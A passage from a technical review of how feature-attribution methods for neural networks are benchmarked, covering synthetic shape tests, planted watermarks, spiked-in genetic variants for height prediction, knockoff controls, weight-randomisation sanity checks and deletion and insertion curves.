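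This objection does not apply to the rule that requires both boxes, because under that rule an empty image clearly has the label 0 and the letter's Shapley value is zero. All but one of the methods still failed at least one bucket, even though the network's accuracy was at least 96.8 percent in each, so those failures are mostly due to the methods.

### Fixing only relative importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, assume less about the network. Their benchmark, BAM, consists of 100,000 photographs of scenes such as bamboo forests and bedrooms, each with an object such as a dog pasted in. Each of ten objects appears equally often in each of ten scenes. One network learns to name the object and another to name the scene. Yang and Kim assume only that the dog matters more to the first network than to the second, without specifying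 how much it matters to either.

They checked this by removing the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about chance level, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 percent.

The dog's importance was harder to control in finer steps. Yang and Kim trained ten more scene networks, with the dog appearing in one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. They expected the dog to matter less for recognising a bamboo forest as more scenes contained it. Removing it lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when it appeared in one to six scenes, and barely changed accuracy when it appeared in seven or more. Yang and Kim sensibly compared the maps with this measured drop in accuracy rather than the gradual decline they had expected. Grad-CAM's maps followed the measured drop closely, while guided backpropagation kept showing the dog's edges.

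Another BAM test adjusted a dog's pixels until adding the dog to a scene barely changed the network's output. Most methods, except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, still gave that region much higher scores with the dog than without it in over 80 percent of images. This is worrying, but part of the result may come from the scoring, which kept only positive attributions. If one half of the dog raised the output by 5 and the other half lowered it by 5, a correct map would show both effects, and BAM would count it as a false alarm.

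The plain gradient did well on BAM but poorly on even the simple rules in SMERF. BAM measures whether the attribution in a region changes when the dog appears, and a noisy map spread over the whole picture may change very little. But SMERF requires most of the attribution to be inside the right object, which a noisy map cannot achieve.

### Varying the problem and the background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, use tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, and change how the class depends on them:

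- In the linear problem, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other.
- In the multiplicative problem, the same shapes scale the background's pixel values instead of being added to them.
- In the rigid problem, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs.

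Each problem comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels outside the shape can become suppressors. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise.

For the rigid problem on smoothed noise, a fully connected network reached 99.5 percent accuracy and a convolutional network 100 percent. Yet a simple edge-detection filter, which ignores the network, matched the shapes better than nearly all of the 16 attribution methods. The shapes were easy for the filter to detect because Clark and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.375 relative to the background, compared with 0.02 in the linear problem, to make the networks accurate. An edge filter would probably do much worse on a faint object in a cluttered photograph.

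XAI-TRIS defines the correct answer by how the images were made, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network using only some of the shape's pixels is equally correct. One of their scores allows for this by measuring only the share of attribution that falls inside the shape. However, it still gives a faithful attribution map a lower score if the network uses the background to cancel noise.

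### What 99 percent accuracy can prove

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) covers class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. It relies much more heavily on accuracy to establish what the networks use. The study placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds the networks have not seen. Four networks reached about 99 percent accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the networks' decisions depend on the shape, and use its pixels as the ground truth for scoring ten attribution methods.

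This inference is partly sound. The background contains no information about the class, so a network using only the background would be right about one time in six. The actual network is right 99 percent of the time, so it must be using the shape.

But it need not use all of the shape. Suppose a square covers 400 pixels and the network recognises it from 100 pixels at the corners, all equally important. Domeniconi and colleagues score maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when a map is proportional to the answer key. A perfectly faithful map would score

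100 / (√100 × √400) = 0.5

while a map that coloured in the whole square would score 1. Their score would therefore prefer the less faithful map.

Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background as an error, which is too strict in two cases. First, the network may respond to pixels outside the shape. Suppose the score for "square" gets 9 points from the square and 2 from a striped shirt nearby, while the next-best class scores 3. The prediction is correct, and a faithful map gives the shirt 2/11 of the attribution, or 18 percent. Second, the shape may be empty, and the way to tell an empty circle from a filled one is to look at the middle, where the background shows through.

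High accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on the background unless the tester has balanced the data. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks on shapes over textured backgrounds in *XAI-Units*. When each shape tended to appear on particular backgrounds, a convolutional network reached 92.5 percent accuracy, and integrated gradients put 53 percent of the attribution inside the shape. With balanced backgrounds, accuracy fell to 86.2 percent, but 95 percent of the attribution was inside the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues balanced their backgrounds too. However, in Lee and colleagues' test, only 68 percent of the attribution for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, was inside the shape even with balanced backgrounds. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the transformer relied on pixels outside the shape or the attribution map was wrong.

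Domeniconi and colleagues could test their assumption by keeping the shape and changing the background, then erasing the corners, edges and interiors one at a time. If the output changed only when the corners were erased, the corners should be treated as the correct answer.

### Telling a bad map from an unexpected model

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses the term "blame problem" for not knowing whether a low score comes from the method or the model. The image tests deal with this problem in different ways.

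| Test | What the answer key treats as important | Check on the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| SMERF | The objects named in the rule | Accuracy in every bucket |
| BAM | The object, more for one network than for another | Accuracy after removing the object or the scene |
| XAI-TRIS | The pixels of the shapes | Overall accuracy |
| Shapes on crowded scenes | All the pixels of the shape and no others | Overall accuracy |

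Agreement with another attribution method does not prove that an answer key is correct. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) compared its answer key with LIME maps, found them very similar, and concluded that the key was correct. This comparison would miss any error that LIME and the key shared.

A better option is to derive the answer from the trained network. FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of computer-drawn birds, makes it possible to remove a beak or a wing and reveal the background behind it. The importance of a part is then

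g = f(image) − f(image without the part)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not give the network a kind of image it was never trained on. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) applied the idea to black-and-white silhouettes of these birds. The best of six methods reached a similarity of only 0.38 with the known answer, where 1 is a perfect match. The known answer is valid even for an inaccurate network, because it describes what that network does. But like single-base ISM, it scores two parts as zero when either alone is enough to identify the bird.

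Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so they know exactly what it computes. Their approach also revealed a third possible source of error, the software. On one hand-built network, the DeepLIFT code in Captum, a popular library, had an average error of 62.9 where the right answer was zero. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues computed attributions for the raw scores and added the normalisation step that the DeepLIFT paper recommends.

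### Whether an easy pass predicts a harder one

In SMERF, passing the simple rules did not predict passing the complex ones. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule never failed on the simple rules but failed in some buckets for every complex rule. The ranking of methods changed less than their scores. The methods that did best on the simple rules mostly stayed ahead on the complex ones, and the weakest still did poorly.

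More realistic pictures lowered the scores again. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. Adding irrelevant objects also lowered the scores, even though the rule hadn't changed. So a developer who tests a method on one object against a plain background will probably overestimate how well it works on a crowded picture.

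XAI-TRIS shows that rankings can change as well. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend activation patterns to deep networks, did well on the linear problem, as their designers intended. They did worse on most of the nonlinear problems, especially when the shapes moved, but did best of all on XOR, where both shapes stay in fixed positions. Their success seems to depend on whether the signal stays in one place, which a linear test with fixed shapes cannot reveal.

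Researchers often say that failing an easy test is more informative than passing one. Kim and colleagues argued in a 2022 conference presentation that methods which fail their tasks will not work as well on real ones, and Yang and Kim make a similar argument. But Lee and colleagues found a failure that was much milder on trained networks than on one they built by hand, in which some features cancel the effect of others. Integrated gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on networks trained to do the same task, even though the trained networks followed the rule less exactly. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer of the gradients are zero.

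## Planting known signals in real photographs and genotypes

Testers can make a benchmark more realistic than drawn shapes by starting with real data and adding one feature whose role they control, such as a watermark on some photographs or an invented variant in people's genetic data. The network then has to handle real fur and backgrounds, or real correlations between genes. But the testers know little about which other features the network should rely on. If a map puts 30 percent of its attribution on the watermark, nobody can tell whether the other 70 percent is in the right places.

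### Making a network use the planted feature

A network may ignore a planted feature. If every dog photograph has a watermark and no cat photograph has one, the network can still recognise a dog by its muzzle. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) found this weakness in an earlier test, where the background of every dog or bird photograph matched the animal's class. The testers had assumed a correct map should highlight only the background, because the network was accurate on backgrounds alone. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures, it was accurate on the animals alone too.

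Their solution is to scramble the labels before planting anything. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. The best expected accuracy without the planted feature is then

max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.8, a network that scores well above 80 percent on a large test set must be using the planted feature. If r is 0.5, nothing in the original photograph helps the network predict the label.

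Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r at 0.5, each on two easily confused bird species and one kind of planted change, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. Seventy were more than 95 percent accurate, so they must have relied almost entirely on the altered part of the image. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution there. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent when the altered part covered 40 percent of the image, compared with 40 percent for a random map.

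A network can also use the absence of a planted feature. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, the network may recognise the second class by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to either edge as correct.

With random labels, however, learning to recognize birds doesn't help the network predict the label, so the photograph is little more than a busy background. The test therefore loses some of the realism that photographs were meant to provide, since a classifier in real use has to weigh the watermark against the animal.

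### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) kept the true labels in *Feature salience*, which re-examined a well-known success of LRP. In that earlier case, the map of a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers concluded that the network had learned to rely on it. Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a translucent logo with text near the top of some of them. In one training setting, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each class had it, and in the third, no photograph did.

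They trained 25 networks per setting, using five splits of the data and five random starts for each split. The table gives the average AUC times 100, where 50 is chance.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

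The first row shows that the network learned the shortcut. It scores best of all when the watermark still marks dogs, and 13 points lower when the watermark is uninformative. The second network's score hardly changes between test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were deconvolution (the DeconvNet method in the SMERF test), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and two versions of LRP, called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They took the absolute value of every score and calculated

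relative importance = average score of a watermark pixel / average score of all pixels

The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12 percent. A relative importance of 1 means that these pixels get 12 percent of the attribution, and a relative importance of 2 means that they get 24 percent. The averages for cat photographs were:

| Watermarks in training | Integrated gradients, with / without watermark | LRP-αβ, with / without watermark |
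|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.89 / 1.11 | 2.11 / 1.01 |
| Half of each class | 1.72 / 1.03 | 1.77 / 0.99 |
| None | 2.44 / 1.17 | 3.18 / 1.13 |

An edge-detection filter like the one in XAI-TRIS scored 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. These scores are close to those of integrated gradients on the first two networks.

Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor accounted for (R-squared). The presence of a watermark in the photograph accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative during training accounted for at most 3%.

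The first figure is less surprising given that a missing watermark is also informative in the first setting. It suggests a cat, so an ideal map might highlight the empty area. But a method with a black baseline has difficulty assigning importance to the absence of something bright, as it did with the black gap at the top of a 4. The second figure is more damaging because someone looking at a single map could not tell whether it came from the network for which the watermark is a shortcut or the one for which it is a nuisance.

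### How much of the effect is brightness

The watermark brightened the photographs, and in the usual coding brighter pixels have larger values. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the coding reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the two networks that had seen watermarks in training. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the relative importance of its area.

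For example, suppose the output contains the term 2x, where x is the value of one pixel, and the watermark raises x from 0.3 to 0.8. With a zero baseline, the pixel's score rises from 0.6 to 1.6. In the reversed coding, x′ = 1 − x, so the same term becomes 2 − 2x′. The watermark now lowers x′ from 0.7 to 0.2, and the absolute score falls from 1.4 to 0.4. Both scores are calculated correctly, but the first measures the pixel against black and the second against white. Few people who look at a heatmap have that choice in mind.

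A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs in a set of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. For every method except deconvolution, the lightness values got more attribution in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had helped predict the class in training.

### Whether the maps could still be faithful

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect the test image and hardly the model. The watermark results don't support a conclusion that strong, because a network that never saw a watermark in training may still respond to one. The third network appears to do so, since its score in the accuracy table falls from 89.8 without watermarks to 87.1 when half of each class has one, and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks are on dogs. The extra drop suggests that the watermark shifts this network's output towards "cat". If so, a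 faithful map should highlight the watermark, and the high values of 2.44 and 3.18 in the table may be correct.

The maps are harder to defend for the network trained with watermarks on half of each class. Its score is 88.6 when watermarks are evenly spread and 88.7 when they are mostly on dogs, so the watermark does not seem to push its output towards either class. Yet the relative importance of the watermark is almost as high as for the network that uses it as a shortcut. Here too the map could be faithful, because the network may be using some watermark pixels to cancel the watermark's effect on others, as suppressors do. Opposite effects can cancel in the output while their absolute scores add up, as with the two halves of the dog in BAM.

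Clark and colleagues could test this by comparing how much the network's output for each photograph changes when the watermark is removed with the sum of the signed scores in the watermark's area. If the signed scores summed to roughly zero for the second network and to a large number for the first, the maps would have contained the right answer, and taking absolute values would have hidden it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, addressed the objection more directly by first checking how networks responded to the planted feature. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They measured how often adding the feature to an image switched the network's prediction to a given class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened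 more than 85 percent of the time for the class that had the feature in training, and "normal" if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every class and every planted feature.

The maps of normal networks highlighted the tag anyway. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated photographs. On hand X-rays, the four methods' average scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks and from 0.65 to 0.81 for spurious ones. On dog photographs, they ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for normal networks and from 0.71 to 0.88 for spurious ones. With the plain gradient, the normal networks' maps of dogs scored slightly higher than the spurious networks' maps (0.76 against 0.71).

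This makes the claim that the maps are unfaithful more credible but doesn't settle it, because a tag can change a class's score without changing the predicted class. If the tag raises one class's score from 1 to 2 while the winning class scores 5, the network counts as normal, but a faithful map should still give the tag some attribution.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that attribution maps hold a significant amount of information on whether a network relies on a planted signal, even when nobody knows the signal in advance. This is compatible with the watermark study, where every method gave slightly more importance to the informative watermark than to the uninformative one. A computer can detect the difference between 1.89 and 1.72 over hundreds of photographs, but a person looking at a few heatmaps probably can't. When Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether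 they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of a network that relied on a spurious signal from 4 to 3 out of 5, and telling people which signals to look for didn't lower it further.

So a highlighted watermark is a reason to test the network with and without the watermark to find out whether the network relies on it.

### Inventing variants that predict height

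The same idea works on genetic data, where an invented variant has the advantage of not standing out visually. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) used the UK Biobank, a database with genetic and health data on about 500,000 people. After quality checks, about 300,000 people and more than half a million variants remained. Variants are places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. A fully connected network with three hidden layers learned to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from these variants. Each input is 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies a person has of the less common letter.

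They added 400 spike-ins, artificial variants with a known relationship to height, in four groups of 100:

- Additive: each copy goes with the same change in height.
- Dominant: one copy goes with the full change.
- Recessive: only two copies go with a change.
- Epistatic: the variants come in pairs, and only the combination goes with a change.

To make an additive spike-in, they started from each person's standardised height y and mixed it with random noise e:

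z = ρy + √(1 − ρ²) × e

They then cut z into the values 0, 1 and 2 so that the genotypes had realistic frequencies. The target correlation ρ was between 0.018 and 0.070, so even the strongest spike-in accounts for about half a percent of the variation in height. Reynolds and Pan call these variants causal, but they made them from height, so the test measures whether a method finds informative variants.

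To rank the variants, they computed attributions for about 33,000 people the network had not seen, took absolute values and averaged over the people. Recall is the share of a group's spike-ins that rank near the top. For the top 1 percent, or 5,530 variants, it was:

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
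| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Linear test of one variant at a time | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A random ranking would find 1 percent of each group, so DeepLIFT without smoothing did no better than chance on recessive variants. Every attribution method found about 20 times as many epistatic variants as chance would. The results depend heavily on the cut-off. In the top 10 percent, DeepLIFT's recall of dominant variants was also 0.99.

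Recall can be low because the network didn't learn the signal well. All the methods found about a fifth of the epistatic spike-ins, with or without smoothing, which may mean that the network learned only about a fifth of them well. Changing the genotypes of one pair and rerunning the network would show whether it had learned that combination. Reynolds and Pan measured recall without such a check, so their results depend on both the network and the method. But all the methods explained the same network, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.39 comes from the methods.

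The perfect recall for spiked-in additive variants probably overestimates recall for real ones. Unlike the spike-ins, real variants have neighbours that people tend to inherit along with them, and a network can spread its weight over the whole group.

### Estimating precision with decoys

Recall says nothing about how many useless variants also rank near the top. To estimate this, Reynolds and Pan trained a separate network with one decoy for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes between people, so that each decoy had the same frequency as its original but no relationship with height. The estimate assumes that useless real variants reach the top as often as decoys do:

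precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group / real variants in the top group)

The top 1 percent of this larger set had 11,703 members. If R of them are real, the other 11,703 − R are decoys, and rearranging the formula gives R = 11,703 / (2 − precision).

| | DeepLIFT | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.768 | 0.916 |
| Real variants | 9,500 | 10,795 |
| Decoys | 2,203 | 908 |
| Real variants minus decoys | 7,297 | 9,887 |

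For DeepLIFT, 2,203 / 9,500 is about 0.232, so the precision is 1 − 0.232 = 0.768. The last row is an estimate of how many of the real variants have some relationship with height. A random ranking would contain as many decoys as real variants and have a precision of 0. SmoothGrad raised DeepLIFT's precision to 0.851 and hardly changed saliency's.

Reynolds and Pan also trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its ten scores by the average. The median was 0.38 for saliency and 0.46 for DeepLIFT, so a variant with an average score of 10 typically varied by about 4 or 5 between networks. They combined recall, precision and stability into an overall score, which was highest for saliency, at 0.66. DeepLIFT scored 0.64 with SmoothGrad and 0.53 without it.

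### Why the plain gradient came first

This order is nearly the reverse of the toy results, where DeepLIFT ranked first on the digit test and did well on planted motifs, while the plain gradient did badly on even the simplest SMERF rules. Reynolds and Pan did not run experiments to explain the order, so the explanation below is an inference from their design.

The baseline is the most likely cause. It is the most common genotype at each position, which for a rare variant is zero copies, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give that position a score of zero in everyone who has the common genotype. Only 10 to 14 percent of people carried each dominant spike-in, so averaging over everyone shrinks its score to roughly an eighth of what it is among carriers.

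In a hypothetical example, 12 percent of people carry a dominant spike-in, and a decoy's less common letter makes up 40 percent of all copies. The most common genotype for the decoy is one copy, and the other 52 percent of people have none or two. The network has a slope of 1 for the spike-in and, by accident, a slope of 0.3 for the decoy.

average DeepLIFT score of the spike-in: 1 × 0.12 = 0.12

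average DeepLIFT score of the decoy: 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.16

DeepLIFT ranks the decoy higher. Saliency uses only the slopes, 1 and 0.3, and ranks the spike-in higher. The same arithmetic could explain DeepLIFT's low recall and its larger number of decoys.

DeepLIFT's low scores for rare variants are correct, because a rare variant contributes little to the height predictions of a whole population. But the benchmark scores methods on how well they find variants of any frequency, which favors saliency.

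Smoothing may have helped DeepLIFT for a related reason. Reynolds and Pan suggest that it suppresses noise in the gradients, but it also moves everyone's inputs slightly away from the baseline. Suppose a person doesn't carry a variant with a slope of 1. If the added noise averages 0.1 for that person, the variant gets a score of 0.1 instead of zero. Once everyone has a nonzero score that depends on the slope, DeepLIFT behaves more like saliency, which fits the jump in dominant recall from 0.39 to 0.99.

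The architecture probably matters too. DeepLIFT's main advantage is that it handles saturation, and a single variant with a tiny effect on height is unlikely to cause any. Before smoothing, the recall of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP differed by at most 0.01 for every effect type, as expected if the network were close to linear in each variant. The motif networks had convolutional detectors with thresholds, so the methods could differ more.

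A simple test would be to divide each variant's DeepLIFT score by its average distance from the baseline and rank the variants again. If DeepLIFT then found nearly all the dominant spike-ins without smoothing, the baseline and the averaging would explain most of the reversal.

### What shuffled decoys miss

A precision of 0.916 doesn't mean that 92 percent of the top variants affect height. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together are correlated. If variant A affects height and a nearby variant B doesn't, B is still associated with height through its correlation with A. Shuffling genotypes between people removes this correlation from B's decoy, so the decoy has no association with height. B can therefore rank among the top variants far more easily than its decoy can.

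Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2019), in *Rejoinder*, give the simplest example. Two variables X₁ and X₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and only X₁ affects the outcome:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ has a covariance of 0.5 with Y only because of X₁. Shuffling X₂ reduces this covariance to almost zero, so we cannot use a shuffled copy to estimate how high a useless variable like X₂ will rank.

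The effect on precision could be large. Suppose 100 variants affect height and each is closely correlated with four neighbours that don't. If all 500 rank at the top and no decoys do, the formula gives a precision of 1, although only 20 percent of them affect height. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their decoys don't reproduce the full correlations of the genome, and name knockoffs as an alternative.

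Knockoffs are artificial variables that keep these correlations. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced them for linear models. The knockoff of X₂ has the same correlation with X₁ as X₂ does, so in the example its covariance with Y is also 0.5. It should also resemble X₂ as little as possible, because otherwise a variable that matters could not score higher than its knockoff. *DeepPIG*, which combines knockoffs with a deep network, states two general conditions. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged, and the knockoffs must add no information about the outcome.

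The researcher gives every variable and every knockoff an importance score and subtracts:

W = score of the variable − score of its knockoff

For a useless variable, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t:

estimated share of false discoveries = (number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

If 100 variables score above the threshold and 10 score below its negative, about 10 of the 100 are probably false positives. This closely resembles the decoy formula, but each variant is compared with a control that shares its correlations. The scores can come from almost any method, including attribution on a deep network.

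Reynolds and Pan mention how much computation knockoffs need for data on this scale. But Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome*, had already built them for 591,513 variants in 350,119 people from the same database. They used a standard statistical model of how people inherit neighbouring variants, so the quality of the knockoffs as controls depends on how accurate that model is.

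Knockoffs cannot separate variants that are nearly identical in the sample, because each variant's knockoff is then nearly identical to it too. Sesia and colleagues therefore tested groups of neighbouring variants. With a target of 10 percent false discoveries, they found 3,284 groups for height when the groups were typically about 226,000 bases wide, but only 173 variants when they tested them individually. Even those 173 may only be correlated with a causal variant that nobody measured.

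Their importance scores came from a linear regression. Repeating the saliency and DeepLIFT comparison using knockoffs instead of shuffled decoys would show whether saliency is still more precise when selecting a non-causal neighbour counts as a mistake.

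## Testing a map against the trained model

A tester who plants a watermark or variant knows the right answer for only that part of the input. Even without knowing any right answers, a tester can change the network or the input and check whether the map and the output respond as they should.

It makes sense to check first that the scores add up to the difference in output. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a software package for experiments on DNA models and warns that other DeepLIFT programs can fail silently. Those programs look up each nonlinear operation in an internal list, and the scores are wrong if the network contains an operation that isn't listed. An incorrect total may be the only sign of this, so the package warns the user when the total is too far off.

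### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, the tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top layer down, and makes a new map after each step. In the label test, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them, and makes a map from that network. An attribution method fails either test if the new map is nearly the same as the original.

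Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed in the parameter test and looked much like the output of an edge detector. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's maps changed.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the tester keeps the signs. Take three pixels with the values 0, 0.2 and 0.9:

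| | Slopes | Gradient × input | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Random network | −2, 1, −1 | 0, 0.2, −0.9 | 0, 0.2, 0.9 |

The absolute values of the scores rank the pixels in the same order for the trained and scrambled networks, because bright pixels get large scores from almost any slope. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in absolute-value maps after scrambling several blocks of the network, although the rank correlation of the signed scores had dropped to zero almost immediately. Testers should therefore compare signed maps. One-hot DNA avoids this problem because the letter present always has the value 1.

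### Why a similar map may be correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the trained network and a random one may both respond to it. If they do, both maps should show the digit, and their similarity is not evidence against the method.

They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and highlighted the object that mattered. The evidence consists of example maps, but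 these are enough to show that the method responds to what a network has learned. The method still fails to separate GATA1 from TAL1, for a known reason.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. First, pure noise does extremely well on the parameter test because two noise maps are unrelated, so the test favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Second, scrambling only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and units that were very active before still tend to dominate the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its old structure. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size. By their formula, when random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution, the less active group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time.

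Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods whose maps do. Some results still count strongly against a method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of VGG16 and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The unscrambled lower layers can explain some similarity, but are unlikely to explain a correlation this high.

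Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. The "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. The "efficient" version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins:

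entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i

result = (entropy after scrambling − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A method that returns noise for every network scores low because its entropy is already high before the scrambling.

The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. The maps from all ten methods changed to some extent, so all ten would pass a yes-or-no test. Hedström and colleagues measured how reliable each version of the test was, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across 16 combinations of data, network and methods, the original version never scored highest, but the best version scored only between 0.55 and 0.74, so the new ranking is not much more reliable than the old one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary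 but not sufficient, which seems right, provided that the task should make a trained network rely on different parts of the input than a random one does.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests change the input and leave the network as it is. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible. It also defined two curves for judging any method's maps. The deletion curve plots the predicted probability of the class as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scoring ones. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

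Suppose an input has five features, A to E. The model's output is 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.2 for C, 0.1 for D and 0.1 for E. Map 1 ranks the features A, B, C, D, E. Map 2 ranks them A, C, D, E, B, because B adds nothing once A is present.

| Features removed or added | Deletion, map 1 | Deletion, map 2 | Insertion, map 1 | Insertion, map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
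| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The area is the sum of the column, with the first and last values counted at half, divided by 5. Map 1 scores better on deletion and map 2 scores better on insertion. Both results are correct, because destroying the prediction requires removing both A and B, but building it up quickly requires only one of them.

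Real comparisons show the same kind of split. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) averaged both areas over 100 images per dataset:

| | Insertion, digits | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, digits | Deletion, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.976 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.044 |

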